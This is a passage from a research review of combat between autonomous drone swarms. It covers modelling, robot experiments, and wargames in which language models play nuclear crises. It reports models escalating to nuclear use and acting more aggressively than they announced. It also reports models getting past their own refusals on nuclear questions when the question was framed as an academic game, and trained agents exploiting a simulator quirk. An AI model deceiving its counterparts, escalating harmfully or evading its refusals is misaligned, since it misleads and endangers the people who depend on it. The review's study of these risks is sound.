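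Walton and colleagues tried two corrections. One scales a drone's influence on the others by its chance of being alive. The other leaves that influence unchanged until the chance falls to 50 per cent, then removes it. With each correction, they calculated how many defenders would make the ship almost certain to survive an attack by 50 drones.

| Effect of a defender on attackers' paths | Attackers' range 10% longer | Defenders' range 10% longer |
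|---|---|---|
| Always at full strength | 21 | 21 |
| In proportion to its chance of being alive | 52 | 37 |
| None once that chance falls to 50 per cent | 65 | 30 |

Without a correction, the result is 21 regardless of which side has the better weapons. This is suspicious, because longer-range weapons should make a difference in a gunfight. Someone who saw only the first column might have mistaken the 21 for the effect of clever positioning.

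Range matters in both corrected versions, but their figures differ by 13 defenders in one case and seven in the other. The version that gives more defenders against stronger attackers gives fewer against weaker ones, so a planner cannot get a safety margin by always using the same version.

To see which versions were accurate, Walton and colleagues used the Monte Carlo method, which repeats a random process many times and averages the results. They set 200 defenders against 2,066 attackers with identical weapons. The defenders flew the paths the computer had already calculated, and this time the simulation destroyed drones at random and removed them completely. Over 200 such battles, the average losses and the ship's chance of survival were close to both corrected versions' predictions. The uncorrected version had greatly overestimated the ship's chances.

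They repeated the check with 50 attackers in four cases, two with too few defenders and two with enough. The corrected versions correctly predicted whether the ship would survive and, when it did not, roughly when the attackers would destroy it. The uncorrected version predicted survival in all four cases.

This is good evidence that the corrections work, at least for average results. But the random simulation uses the same rules of movement and the same weapon formulas as the model, so it is not evidence that a real battle would follow the model. Walton and colleagues say this, and warn against treating their figures as requirements for any real defence. The defenders in their model also keep to their planned paths whatever happens, so the survivors never regroup to fill a gap.

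The scaling study's rule of twice the effective number allows a rough comparison. If the fire rates are equal and the attackers' range is 10 per cent longer, the rule requires about 97 defenders against 50 attackers, compared with 52 or 65 in the corrected models. If the defenders have the longer range, it requires about 69, compared with 37 or 30. Some of the difference is expected, because the scaling study's defenders fly straight at the enemy instead of following optimised paths, and the two studies model weapons differently. A planner with both papers would still have to decide which better matched the available drones.

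### When the enemy's rules are a guess

All these results assume that the attackers' rules are known. Clark and colleagues kept the attackers' avoidance distance at 6 throughout, but a real enemy could change it with a software update. If the attackers kept 12 units away instead, the kill rate of a defender with a range of 4 would fall to about one-fiftieth of its value at 6. But the attackers would have to take a longer detour and might find it harder to reach the ship. New simulations would be needed to find out whether the larger distance helps them overall.

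An enemy could also program its drones to ignore the defending drones. Then no defending drone, intact or destroyed, could herd them, and any plan that relied on herding would fail. Drones programmed this way would be easier to shoot, so this might be a bad choice in most battles, but it would be a good one against a defender who had bought only enough drones to protect the ship by herding.

Walton and colleagues suggest that defenders could identify the enemy's tactics during the battle. The neural network mentioned earlier can distinguish four tactics by whether the attackers communicate and how they steer towards a target. A later version plans the defenders' movements to provoke reactions that reveal the attackers' tactic. This would help against an enemy that uses one of the four, but the network might misclassify a fifth tactic as one of them, and the defenders would then respond to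 the wrong attack.

The best a planner can do in advance is probably to simulate many possible sets of enemy rules and prepare for the worst of them. Analysts can feed the results into the empirical games described earlier, where the enemy also chooses its rules, to get odds for each set of rules, but not a bound. Simulation can disprove a claim that no attacker will ever get through by finding one that does, but it cannot prove the claim for rules that nobody thought to simulate.

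With large swarms, it is easy to overlook errors in a simulation's assumptions because the simulated outcome is nearly certain. In the random version of Lanchester's model, Blue's 100 drones beat the enemy's 60 more than 999,999 times in a million. But this figure accounts only for chance in the shooting. If there is a 10 per cent chance that the enemy's software makes its drones four times as effective as assumed, Blue's chance of losing is about 10 per cent, and running the original simulation more times will not reveal this.

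Like the equations for colliding swarms, these models cannot show whether a battle would start, because their drones treat the other side as enemies from the outset and fire based only on distance. To study how a false alarm spreads, researchers would have to add sensors that sometimes give false readings and software that determines whether to accept each reading.

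## Experiments with real robots and trained agents

A prediction that holds in simulation may fail with real drones, because their motors respond late, their radios lose messages and their safety software overrides commands. Researchers who have checked usually find the kinds of group behaviour that the models predict, but the predicted settings at which a group switches from one kind to another can be wrong by a factor of two.

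### Real robots among virtual ones

Flying a hundred drones at one another is expensive and risky, so the NRL group used mixed reality, in which a few real robots and many simulated ones move together. Cameras track the real robots. A computer calculates how all the robots, real and simulated, would push and pull on each other, and sends the real ones their next commands.

Schwartz and colleagues used this method to collide two swarms in a room 15 metres square. In one run, eight real drones met eight virtual ones. In another, five real and 45 virtual drones met 50 virtual ones. Both times the swarms formed a mill, which is possible in theory if the coupling is above the critical value that Hindes and colleagues derived. Schwartz's team had to increase the strength and range of the repulsion to keep the real drones from hitting each other, but mills still formed.

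The theory's most useful claim is that swarms cannot capture each other when their coupling is below a threshold. To test that, the researchers would have to lower the coupling until mills stopped forming and compare that value with the formula. Schwartz and colleagues call their results preliminary and did not measure the threshold. They also strengthened the repulsion for safety, which should raise the predicted threshold. Hindes and colleagues have so far tested their newer theory, about one swarm turning another around, only on simulated wheeled robots that all know one another's positions.

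Both theories leave out delay, but an earlier experiment with a single swarm included it. In *Delay Induced Swarm Pattern Bifurcations in Mixed Reality Experiments*, Edwards, deZonia and colleagues (2020) flew one real quadrotor with 49 simulated ones and made each react to where the others had been some time before. In theory, a swarm with little delay flies in one direction. With more delay, it forms a ring whose members circle a fixed centre in either direction, and with even more, it gathers into a cluster that travels around a circle. Edwards and colleagues increased the delay by 0.3 seconds every ten seconds. The ring appeared at a delay of between 1.8 and 2.4 seconds, and the rotating cluster at between 3.6 and 4.2 seconds.

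In other runs, they chose settings well inside the range for each pattern and measured its size and speed.

| | Predicted | Measured |
|---|---|---|
| Radius of ring | 0.66 m | 0.68 m |
| Time to circle the ring | 20.9 s | 21.2 s |
| Radius of rotating cluster's path | 0.32 m | 0.26 m |
| Time for cluster to go round | 6.6 s | 5.7 s |

The agreement is good for the ring and fair for the cluster. But both comparisons use averages over the whole swarm, and 49 of its 50 members were simulated. The real quadrotor lagged behind the rotating cluster and never joined it, because its built-in safety software prevented rapid acceleration. Giving it a different coupling from the others did not help.

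Edwards and colleagues also combined three small real boats in a tank with 12 simulated ones. All 15 had to avoid collisions, and this could have destroyed the patterns. The patterns survived, although some rings were thicker than expected and some boats swung in towards the centre.

The switching points were harder to predict. In three runs from similar starting conditions, the swarm switched from the ring to the rotating cluster at delays of 3.5, 4.0 and 4.8 seconds. Near the switch, both patterns are stable and the outcome depends on how the swarm started and how long it has spent at each delay, so even the exact delay is only enough to predict the odds of each pattern.

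Experiments with other robots have found similar errors. *Simulate Less, Expect More* (2023) compares nine runs with real robots to a simulated map of the settings that produce milling. Five runs matched the map, and in the other four the robots milled more easily than predicted. That error would be harmless to a designer who wants a mill, but not to a defender relying on two swarms to scatter. In *Visual collective behaviors on spherical robots* (2024), ten ball-shaped robots formed stable mills over a wide range of settings, but delays in their avoidance rule led to some collisions.

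### Ten drones and an intruder

For *Flocking phase transition and threat responses in bio-inspired autonomous drone swarms* (2025), Verdoucq, Trendafilov and colleagues flew a swarm of ten 500-gram quadrotors outdoors near Bordeaux in April 2025. Winds were about 20 km/h, with gusts of up to 33 km/h. In some flights, they sent an eleventh drone through the group as an intruder.

Each drone responds only to the two neighbours that influence it most. An attraction gain sets how strongly it turns towards them, and an alignment gain sets how strongly it turns to match their headings. If the alignment gain is low, the drones stay together but fly in different directions. When the gain is high enough, they form a school and all fly the same way. The degree of alignment fluctuates most in a critical region between these two states.

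The researchers held the attraction gain at 0.5 and varied the alignment gain from 0.025 to 0.4. The critical region was between 0.05 and 0.075 in simulation, but between 0.1 and 0.2 in flight. An engineer who relied on the simulations and chose 0.1 to get a steady school would have put the real drones at the edge of the critical region, where they were least steady.

Verdoucq and colleagues attribute most of this shift to their simplified flight model, which represents everything between a command and the drone's response as a single lag of 1.1 seconds. Wind, communication delays and transmission errors, which the simulation left out, made the flight data noisier. There was also much less flight data, since a battery lasted 15 to 20 minutes while each simulated setting had 100 five-minute runs.

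Group size also affects collective behaviour. In simulation, 20 drones needed about twice the alignment gain that 10 did to form a steady school. A developer who tested 10 drones and then fielded 20 with the same software might therefore see a different kind of behaviour, even with no enemy present.

The intruder flew straight at the centre of the swarm, and the other drones were programmed to steer away from it. In the cloud state, the swarm split vertically as the intruder passed, and its alignment stayed fairly low. In the schooling state, the swarm also split, but the drones kept flying in nearly the same direction. In both cases the two parts rejoined about five seconds after the intruder had gone.

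The swarm's responses varied more near the critical region. In one encounter just above that region, at a gain of 0.225, the intruder approached head-on and the drones' alignment fell sharply as they turned. In another, in the critical state, alignment rose sharply. The swarm recovered within seconds both times, so its recovery would have been easier to predict than its manoeuvre.

The intruder also raised the gain needed for a school. In simulation, the swarm was fully aligned at a gain of 0.1 on its own, but needed about 0.3 with an intruder present. The flights showed a shift in the same direction. A swarm that schools steadily when tested alone could therefore lose its alignment when an opponent arrives.

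Verdoucq and colleagues see advantages in operating near the critical region, because simulated swarms there recovered from an intruder much faster than schools did. They acknowledge that such swarms are also more sensitive to measurement errors. In flight, the real drones took about five seconds to form a school after the alignment gain rose from 0.075 to 0.4, and about 15 seconds to return to a cloud after it fell. An opponent who could detect the change would have more time to exploit the return to a cloud.

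### Swarm against swarm

In February 2017, researchers from Georgia Tech and the US Naval Postgraduate School flew two swarms of ten aircraft against each other, though winning was not the aim for either swarm. In Georgia Tech's *Swarms of Autonomous Aerial Vehicles Test New Dogfighting Skills* (2017), one of the researchers says that, as far as he knew, this was the first such test in which people sent only high-level commands.

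That April, the US military's research agency, DARPA, held a larger contest in which teams from the Army, Navy and Air Force academies played a version of capture the flag in a cube of airspace 500 metres on a side. According to DARPA's *Service Academies Swarm Challenge Pushes the Boundaries of Autonomous Swarm Capabilities* (2017), each team could field a mix of up to 25 fixed-wing drones and quadrotors at a time. Teams scored by hitting opponents with simulated weapons, by landing on the other team's flag, and by launching many aircraft quickly and keeping them in the air.

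Navy beat Army 70–37 with 20 aircraft against 25. If the aircraft had been identical and had fought to the finish, Lanchester's square law predicts that Army would have won with 15 left. Counting aircraft would have predicted the wrong winner, but the match does not refute the law, because the two sides differed in their mix of aircraft and their tactics, and some of the points were for logistics. In the final, Navy beat Air Force 86–81 after the lead had changed four times. The tournament had only three matches, too few to estimate each side's odds in a rematch with any confidence.

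Launch speed mattered more than one would expect from the models in the last section, whose swarms start the battle already in the air. DARPA attributes Air Force's win over Army to how quickly Air Force built up a larger swarm. Georgia Tech's *Student Teams Compete in Service Academies Swarm Challenge* (2017) reports that crews could spend only about 30 seconds on each aircraft. Even at that rate, launching 30 aircraft one at a time would take 15 minutes, half the length of a round.

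The radio network also reached its limits with 60 aircraft flying in the final, which made it harder for both teams to send commands and update their tactics. Practice flights could hardly have revealed this problem, because no team had flown more than four aircraft at once before the competition.

The teams prepared with a simulator that could run thousands of battles. One tactic, "Greedy Shooter", sent each aircraft after the nearest enemy and succeeded half the time in simulation, although several aircraft might chase the same target. The event showed that students could get two large swarms to fight a mock battle, but neither DARPA nor Georgia Tech gives a forecast to compare with the scores, so it didn't test whether anyone could predict the result.

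### Herding an attacker

Defenders can also try to steer attackers away. Chipade, Panagou and colleagues developed a method in which defending drones gather in the attackers' path, surround them in a ring joined by nets, and move the ring to a safe place. *Aerial Swarm Defense by StringNet Herding* includes a simulation in which 18 attackers split into three groups and 18 defenders divided up to catch them all.

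The experiment with real drones used three defenders and one attacker in a netted outdoor enclosure at the University of Michigan. The attacker headed for the protected area, then turned away when it detected the defenders. They had surrounded it after 77 seconds and brought it to the safe corner after 149. The drones had no physical nets between them, and a computer on the ground calculated the commands for all four.

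The study proves, under assumptions about speed and formation, that if the attackers start far enough away, the defenders will gather on the attackers' shortest path to the protected area before the attackers get there. The experiment did not test this guarantee because the enclosure was too small to include the gathering stage. The study also sets no limit on how long the defenders take to surround the attackers, who might still reach the protected area first.

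Herding works only on attackers that avoid defenders, so the researchers plan to combine it with interception to handle a wider range of attacks.

### Agents trained against each other

People wrote the rules for all the robots described so far. In reinforcement learning, a program instead tries different actions and becomes more likely to repeat those that earn rewards. When two programs train against each other, each has to adapt as the other improves, and they can discover tactics their developers did not expect.

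The best-known example is a hide-and-seek study that OpenAI published in 2019. Simulated hiders and seekers played in a space with movable boxes and ramps, and their rewards depended only on whether the seekers could see the hiders. The hiders learned to build shelters from boxes, and the seekers then learned to use ramps to get in. The hiders responded by locking the ramps in place. The seekers then learned to climb onto a box and ride it to the shelter, because the simulation let them move the box while standing on it.

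A list of the tactics the developers had thought of would not have included riding boxes. A limit built into the simulation, such as making boxes immovable when someone stands on them, would have prevented this. The tactic also depended on a quirk of the simulator, much as ghost herding does, and would probably fail with real boxes. Developers who train weapons in simulation may therefore find both useful tactics they did not expect and tactics that work only in the simulator.

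Some unprogrammed behaviour does carry over to real robots. *Superhuman Safe and Agile Racing through Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes real drones that flew at up to 22 metres per second in races of up to four. They trained against varied opponents, including earlier versions of themselves, and learned to block rivals, to yield when overtaking was unsafe, and to allow for the turbulent air behind other drones. They had half as many collisions as drones trained alone and, without further training, finished more than 90 per cent of their races against expert human pilots.

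This is encouraging, since human pilots do not fly like the programs in training. But an interceptor may want to cause a crash, which racers all want to avoid. Results for interception have so far been less reassuring. In *Agile Interception of a Flying Target using Competitive Reinforcement Learning* (2026), agents sometimes responded poorly or crashed when an opponent flew erratically or hovered, and an enemy could easily try both.

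One reason is that a program that trains only against its opponent's latest version can lose the ability to beat earlier ones. *Intercepting an Agile Target with Net-Carrying Drones using Competitive Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes a common remedy, which is to keep a pool of past opponents and train most often against the hardest to beat.

Sánchez Roncero, Cai and colleagues (2025), in *Learned Controllers for Agile Quadrotors in Pursuit-Evasion Games*, tested a version of this remedy on programs controlling a pursuing drone and an evading drone. Without it, training tended to cycle through strategies, as in the rock-paper-scissors example described earlier. Programs trained with the remedy did better against a range of learned opponents and could still cope with earlier strategies. These programs also worked without retraining on two real 40-gram drones, in 42 flights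 against both learned opponents and simpler programs.

Trained programs can also handle some changes in an attacker's formation. *Task-Oriented Formation Decision via Reinforcement Learning* (2026) trained defenders to herd a swarm, then tested them in simulation against new kinds of attack, though all the attackers could still be herded. The defenders succeeded against a V-shaped formation, two swarms from different directions, and a second swarm that appeared after they had surrounded the first.

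Training a program against a larger pool of opponents therefore makes it more robust, but its success rate against that pool shows only how likely it is to succeed against similar opponents.

### When nobody shoots

No drone physically destroyed another in these experiments, so the experiments cannot show which of the loss models in *Modeling Large-Scale Adversarial Swarm Engagements using Optimal Control* is most accurate. Researchers could approximate real losses by ordering each "destroyed" drone to land and making the others ignore it. They could then check whether the survivors regroup as predicted.

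The robots also had unusually good information. In the mixed-reality and herding experiments, a central computer tracked every robot on both sides. The Bordeaux drones received commands through a ground station, and in DARPA's contest each aircraft had information about all the others. Georgia Tech notes that this would not be so in real combat. An enemy would try to hide its drones and jam the radios, which could shift the switching points further than the delays and wind in these experiments did.

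The small number of flights is another limitation. Even if all 42 flights by Sánchez Roncero and colleagues had gone perfectly, the true failure rate could plausibly be as high as 7 per cent. A few flights can disprove a bound, since a single mill below the critical coupling would do so, but estimating the odds of a rare failure takes many more.

Like the models, these experiments provide little evidence about how a battle might start, because the intruder near Bordeaux really was flying at the swarm and the teams in California knew they were there to fight.

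## Wargames with human players and language models

In a wargame, players make decisions for the sides in an imagined conflict, and rules or an umpire determine the consequences. Because the players choose how each side reacts, rather than equations of motion fixing it in advance, a wargame can show how people interpret an enemy's machines and when they decide to shoot. Researchers have recently also run wargames in which the players are large language models, programs such as ChatGPT that learn from vast amounts of text and generate more of it.

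### A blockade run partly by machines

Yuna Huh Wong and colleagues at RAND, an American research institute, described an early game of this kind in *Deterrence in the Age of Thinking Machines* (2020). The game was set in a future crisis in East Asia between China on one side and the United States and Japan on the other, and all three had many autonomous systems. According to a summary by Japan's Sasakawa Peace Foundation (2020), China left many battlefield decisions to AI but still had people aboard much of its equipment, while the allies kept people in charge of decisions and relied more on unmanned vehicles.

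China began by declaring that it would impose its will on the region. The Americans launched a cyberattack that cut a Chinese aircraft carrier off from Laoshi, China's central AI decision-support system, but the carrier was so old-fashioned that losing the connection made little difference. The allies then held a large exercise around the Senkaku Islands with their ships' missile defences set to fully autonomous, and China only watched.

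Next, China's AI sent one destroyer to blockade one Japanese port. The Americans could not see the point, and the blockade failed. China turned to unrestricted submarine warfare and sank an unmanned Japanese cargo ship. When the allies sent anti-submarine forces, China shot down their unmanned aircraft. The allies then sank a Chinese submarine with its crew aboard, causing the first deaths of the game. China responded with a full-scale missile attack on the allied fleets. The fleets took casualties and withdrew out of range. The game ended with China declaring victory, but the American side said it would have considered attacking China's carriers next.

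This is an example of inadvertent escalation, in which one side's deliberate acts lead the other side to escalate, though nobody intended that effect. China may have seen attacks on unmanned ships and aircraft as low-risk because nobody died, but they led the allies to sink a crewed submarine. CNA's *Summary Impact of Unmanned Systems to Escalation Dynamics*, a review of real operations, makes the same point as The Forge about the risks governments take with unmanned systems.

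RAND also reports that the speed of autonomous systems led to inadvertent escalation in the game, but the sequence of moves supports this less clearly. The allies sank the submarine after deciding that China's behaviour had become unacceptable, and they seem to have had time to consider that decision. The Sasakawa summary puts more weight on the confusing behaviour of China's AI and on how easy it was to attack something unmanned. A game that people play move by move is also a poor test of whether machines would act too fast for people to keep up.

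RAND thought escalation was least likely when people make the decisions and machines are exposed to attack, and most likely when machines make the decisions and people are exposed. But the arrangement it considered safer left the allies reacting while China chose when to escalate. Players also changed their systems' level of autonomy to signal resolve, as in the automated blockade that Sacks describes.

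RAND calls the study exploratory and recommends games with other scenarios. The Sasakawa summary adds that how a wargame unfolds depends on who plays it. One game can show that a path to war is possible, but not how likely it is.

### Robots as bait

Tarraf, Gilmore and colleagues (2020), in *An Experiment in Tactical Wargaming with Platforms Enabled by Artificial Intelligence*, describe another RAND wargame, which simulated a smaller battle. They adapted a commercial tabletop game about American and Russian ground forces. Participants played it once as a baseline and once with robotic combat vehicles, some fully autonomous and others remotely operated. The new rules covered enemy countermeasures such as jamming.

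The enemy could easily exploit weaknesses in the remotely operated vehicles, which gives commanders a reason to prefer full autonomy. Players used the robots as armed scouts, and often explicitly as bait. Lanchester's equations treat every lost vehicle as lost fighting strength, but a commander may sacrifice a robot to find out where the enemy is. An analyst using the equations would need to know how many vehicles each side was willing to lose in this way.

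Tarraf and colleagues say that both the play and the representation of the robots could be more realistic. They recommend such games mainly to help soldiers and engineers work out what a new system needs to do. With only two games, they could not estimate how often either side would win.

### When the enemy's software is unknown

In early 2023, the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank, ran wargames as a controlled experiment, which it reported in *Algorithmic Stability*. The 29 players, each with at least ten years of national security experience, advised Green State, a nuclear power whose ally was in a dispute with another nuclear power, Purple State. CSIS randomly divided the players into two groups with identical briefings, except that only one group knew how extensively Purple used AI.

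Purple followed a script the players did not know about. The first round was a crisis without fighting, and each player chose three responses from a menu of 24. In the second, Purple fired missiles at an airfield and a naval base, killing four of Green's military advisers. In the third, it attacked much more widely, hitting Green's early-warning radars and satellites among other targets.

On most measures the two groups did not differ significantly. They combined diplomacy, economic pressure and military force in similar ways, and gave similar estimates of the risk of nuclear escalation. They differed in the third round, when the players who did not know about Purple's AI chose a stronger conventional response, and some of them argued for "escalating to de-escalate". This result fits the strike-or-hold game, where uncertainty about the enemy's machine can be enough to make striking the better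 choice.

CSIS takes the similarities as evidence against the view that AI is inherently escalatory. But with about 15 people in each group, a test would usually detect a difference only if it were at least as large as the normal spread between individuals. The one significant difference may also be a false positive, because CSIS reports at least six comparisons, and six independent tests at the usual 5 per cent level would produce at least one false positive about a quarter of the time.

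CSIS acknowledges that it had few observations, and suggests that future games include more levels of AI capability and more players from outside the United States. Because both groups faced a rival with AI, the games could not show whether AI itself makes escalation more likely. They also did not test a flash war, since Purple followed a script and Green's players had time to talk.

In those discussions, some players worried that if they cut Purple's communications, its algorithms would keep giving advice based on outdated information, a problem that a simulation might miss. An attack meant to weaken an enemy's software could therefore make its behaviour harder to predict.

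### The first games between language models

Rivera, Mukobi and colleagues (2024), in *Escalation Risks from Language Models in Military and Diplomatic Decision-Making*, replaced all the human players with language models. In each simulation, the same model ran eight fictional nations, which interacted for 14 simulated days. Each day the nations chose from 27 actions, ranging from trade talks to nuclear attack, and a separate model described the consequences. The researchers tested five models in simulations that began with a neutral situation, an invasion or a cyberattack.

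All five models showed sudden escalation that was hard to predict. They tended to build up arms against each other, and in rare cases they used nuclear weapons. Rivera and colleagues caution that the wording of their instructions probably affected the results, which are not strong evidence of how such models would behave in general.

*Human vs. Machine* (Lamparth, Corso and colleagues, 2024) compared language models with people in a crisis that involved an autonomous weapon. The researchers recruited 214 national security experts, in 48 teams, to advise the American president during a confrontation near Taiwan. Each team first recommended rules for using a new AI-enabled weapon against small Chinese vessels. The president then used the weapon regardless of the team's advice, and it misfired and caused Chinese casualties. Each team then had to plan what to do next.

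Lamparth and colleagues varied what they told the teams about the weapon's accuracy and the crew's training. Neither had a detectable effect on the human teams' decisions, which is worrying if governments expect commanders to be more careful with less reliable weapons. The teams' decisions did change depending on whether China then escalated or held back.

Three OpenAI models played the same game separately, each simulating whole teams of advisers. GPT-3.5 chose 16 of the 21 possible actions about as often as the experts did, while GPT-4 did so for ten actions and GPT-4o for nine. All three were more likely than the experts to recommend holding fire unless fired upon, but the two newer models were also more willing to let the AI weapon select targets automatically. The simulated advisers hardly ever disagreed. Describing them all as pacifists or as aggressive sociopaths made no significant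 difference.

### Twenty-one nuclear crises

In *AI Arms and Influence*, Payne (2026) tested newer models in longer games. GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash each played six games against each of the others and one against a copy of itself, for a total of 21 games and 329 turns. The two sides were nuclear powers loosely based on the United States and the Soviet Union around 1960. The seven scenarios included a threat to an alliance, competition for resources, fear of a first strike and a threat to a regime's survival.

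On each turn, a model assessed the situation, forecast its opponent's next action, announced what it intended to do and then chose what to actually do. Both sides moved at the same time. They chose from 30 steps of escalation, ranging from complete surrender to strategic nuclear war. Payne scored each step up to a maximum of 1,000, with nuclear use starting at 450, but the models saw only written descriptions of the steps.

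At least one side used tactical nuclear weapons in 95 per cent of the games and threatened a strategic nuclear strike in 76 per cent. The only game without nuclear use was a 40-turn match of GPT-5.2 against itself. No model chose any of the eight steps that involved a concession. When one side took a nuclear-level action, including threats, the other de-escalated only a quarter of the time.

Much depended on whether the scenario had a deadline.

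| | Claude Sonnet 4 | GPT-5.2 | Gemini 3 Flash |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wins without a deadline | 6 of 6 | 0 of 4 | 1 of 4 |
| Wins with a deadline | 2 of 6 | 6 of 8 | 3 of 8 |
| Games in which it used tactical nuclear weapons | 86% | 64% | 79% |

The wins exclude games in which a model played a copy of itself. GPT-5.2 rarely used nuclear weapons in games without a deadline but used them in every game with one. Someone who had tested it only in games without a deadline would have seriously misjudged it. Payne notes that the deadlines belonged to particular scenarios, so other features of those scenarios may have contributed to the difference.

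### How the models misjudged each other

The models made this mistake about GPT-5.2. In one game with a 12-turn limit, Claude was close to winning on turn 11. GPT-5.2 had not carried out an earlier nuclear threat, and Claude interpreted this as a sign of weakening resolve. GPT-5.2 then escalated to a strategic nuclear threat and won. In another game, GPT-5.2 had mostly shown restraint for 18 turns, and Gemini predicted that it would stay below the nuclear threshold. GPT-5.2 launched a nuclear campaign on turn 19. In a third game, Gemini noted that GPT-5.2's empty threats might hide a real strike, but still forecast only another threat.

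In open-ended games, the models' forecasts were wrong by an average of 85 points for Claude, 97 for GPT-5.2 and 149 for Gemini. Claude usually did what it had announced when the stakes were low, but at higher levels 60 to 70 per cent of its actions went further than it had announced. GPT-5.2 attributed this to poor self-control, while Payne considers it a deliberate strategy.

Payne's games also included accidents, in which a nuclear-level action had a 5 to 15 per cent chance of turning into one that was one to three steps higher. The opponent was not told that this was unintended. Accidents occurred in 86 per cent of the games. GPT-5.2 never chose all-out nuclear war, but twice an accident turned its lesser nuclear action into all-out nuclear war. Limiting what software may choose therefore limits what happens only if the weapons reliably carry out the choice.

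The game's rules encouraged escalation. The side that took the more escalatory action gained territory in proportion to the gap between the two actions, and a large enough lead won the game outright. Payne sees GPT-5.2's defeats in open-ended games as evidence that opponents exploit restraint, but under this rule, restraint would tend to lose even against an opponent that was not trying to exploit it.

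Critics could also say that the Cold War setting prompted the models to act out Cold War strategy. Payne replies that each model played both sides and that the three behaved very differently with the same background information. This is a good reason to think the setting did not determine everything, but the setting or the rules could still have made all three more aggressive.

Payne acknowledges that 21 games are too few for firm statistics. The games were not a random sample of all crises under these rules, so the figure of 95 per cent does not estimate the odds of nuclear use in a real crisis. Even if they had been, the true share with nuclear use could plausibly be as low as 76 per cent.

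### The same question five times

Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues (2026) used many more trials but a much simpler task in *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark*. They asked eight models to recommend a course of action in 151 scenarios that experts had written. They turned these scenarios into 9,514 questions by changing the country involved and adding sentences that raised the pressure. They asked each model every question five times, which produced about 380,000 responses.

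In the 76 escalation scenarios, the models could recommend not escalating, or threatening or using conventional or nuclear force. They recommended nuclear use less than 2 per cent of the time, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 never did. Nuclear threats were more common, at 8 to 22 per cent depending on the model.

These figures differ from Payne's partly because of what each study counts. Payne's games averaged 31 decisions. If each decision had an independent 2 per cent chance of nuclear use, just under half of the games would include it. The rest of the difference presumably comes from Payne's rules, deadlines and reacting opponents, and from differences between the models.

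The models often gave different answers to the same question. All five answers agreed for only 43 per cent of the escalation questions, and for 24 per cent a model recommended a nuclear option in some runs but not in others. The most consistent model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, gave the same answer all five times for 72 per cent of the questions, which made it easier to predict, but it also recommended nuclear use most often.

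The country being advised affected the models' recommendations more than the added sentences about threats to national survival and nuclear strikes did. On average, the models recommended a nuclear threat or nuclear use 31 per cent of the time when advising North Korea and 10 per cent when advising the United States. Jensen and colleagues point out that this gap may partly reflect real differences in nuclear policy. The added sentences raised the rate by at most eight percentage points.

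With this many responses, the researchers could estimate fairly precisely how likely each answer was, but only for these questions and these model versions. They had no human answers for comparison. Each question was also asked separately, so the benchmark cannot show how two models would react to each other over time.

### Whether the models or the games cause escalation

In *Managing Escalation in Off-the-Shelf Large Language Models*, Elbaum and Panter (2025) ran a simplified version of the game by Rivera and colleagues using one small model, Mistral-7B. Lowering the model's temperature, which controls how random its output is, from 1 to nearly zero reduced the average escalation score by 48 per cent. Adding fewer than 50 words to the prompt, asking the model to consider ways to de-escalate, reduced the score by 57 per cent and eliminated nuclear attacks.

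Elbaum and Panter conclude that calls to restrict such models are premature, but they ran each version only ten times, and ten runs without a nuclear attack are compatible with a true rate of one in four. They also did not measure whether the nations still achieved their goals. The result is discouraging for anyone trying to predict an enemy's software, because a few secret sentences could change its behaviour substantially.

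The models' objectives may matter even more. *Where Does AI Escalation Come From?* (League and Dawson, 2026) describes a simulated border crisis between two nuclear powers in which language models could propose any move. The models avoided war when they set their own goals, even after one side received new tactical nuclear weapons. But they used nuclear weapons when the researchers told that side to settle the dispute on its own terms.

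League and Dawson ran each version only a few times. Unlike Payne's games, theirs also had no menu of moves, so League and Dawson cannot tell which difference mattered. They propose running one model through one scenario a few hundred times, changing only the goals and the format of the moves. Until someone does this, it remains unclear how much of the escalation in earlier studies came from the models and how much from the games.

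Panda and Reddie (2026), in *I'm Sorry, Dave. I'm Afraid I Can't De-escalate*, blame the models' escalation on their training texts. Books on nuclear strategy contain much more about threats and resolve than about accepting defeat, and governments publicly exaggerate their willingness to use nuclear weapons. This is plausible, but it does not explain why the same model behaves so differently when its goal or deadline changes.

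*Don't Want Your LLM to Recommend Nuclear Strike?* (2026) describes a simple game in which launching a nuclear weapon is always the winning move. Jensen and colleagues report that some models recommended a strike far less often when they reasoned in Japanese instead of English. Several models refused to answer direct questions about nuclear use but took part when the researchers presented the decision as a move in an academic game, so a refusal in one test does not guarantee a refusal in another.

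### From text to weapons and governments

Panda and Reddie consider it a category error to treat games between language models as wargames. They think wargames are for studying human judgement, and that these games show only how the models behave. RUSI's *AI Will Not Start Nuclear War* likewise argues that such abstract games offer little insight into real escalation, and it uses a language model to explore detailed scenarios rather than to make predictions. Lamparth and colleagues' results support the objection, since real advisers argue with one another and a government's decision may depend on who wins.

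League and Dawson reply that the models are worth studying in their own right if they will help to make decisions. This is a reason to run the games, but it does not make the models a good substitute for governments. To predict a crisis, researchers would also need to know how officials respond to a model's advice, including when they ignore it.

The games are even further from the control of weapons. A language model reads a description of a crisis and chooses a policy, so these studies do not test the split-second false alarm in Altmann and Sauer's scenario. They are more relevant to decisions about the weapon, such as when to switch it to autonomous mode and how to respond after it misfires.

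Participants in a workshop for the Atlantic Council's *How NATO can integrate AI to prevail in future algorithmic warfare* (2026) discussed how to respond to an imagined attack by a mass of AI-enabled drones in the Baltic region. They most favoured diplomacy and electronic warfare, followed by conventional strikes, cyberattacks and directed-energy weapons such as lasers. They considered it politically unacceptable for NATO to use the electromagnetic pulse from a nuclear explosion to stop the drones over its own territory.

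The Atlantic Council concludes from the workshop, interviews and several future scenarios that AI does not by itself raise or lower the threshold for using nuclear weapons. The threshold depends on which targets an attack hits and how much damage and how many casualties it causes. But the speed and opacity of AI leave more room for human error and misjudgement. In one of the less likely scenarios, an adversary does use nuclear weapons against AI-enabled forces. These conclusions are expert opinions, and people may choose differently under attack than in a workshop.

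The Atlantic Council also warns that as military AI becomes more complex, it will be harder to tell a malfunction from enemy interference. In Payne's games, a model at least learned when its own action had escalated by accident. A real government whose drones opened fire unexpectedly might not know whether its software had failed or an enemy had tampered with it.

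## What has been observed in war and in financial markets

Autonomous weapons have killed people in Ukraine, but nearly all the reported attacks were on people, vehicles and buildings rather than other autonomous weapons. Evidence about machines that react to each other comes mostly from accidents between friendly systems and from stock exchanges, where trading programs interact constantly and regulators can examine the records.

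### Drones that choose their own targets

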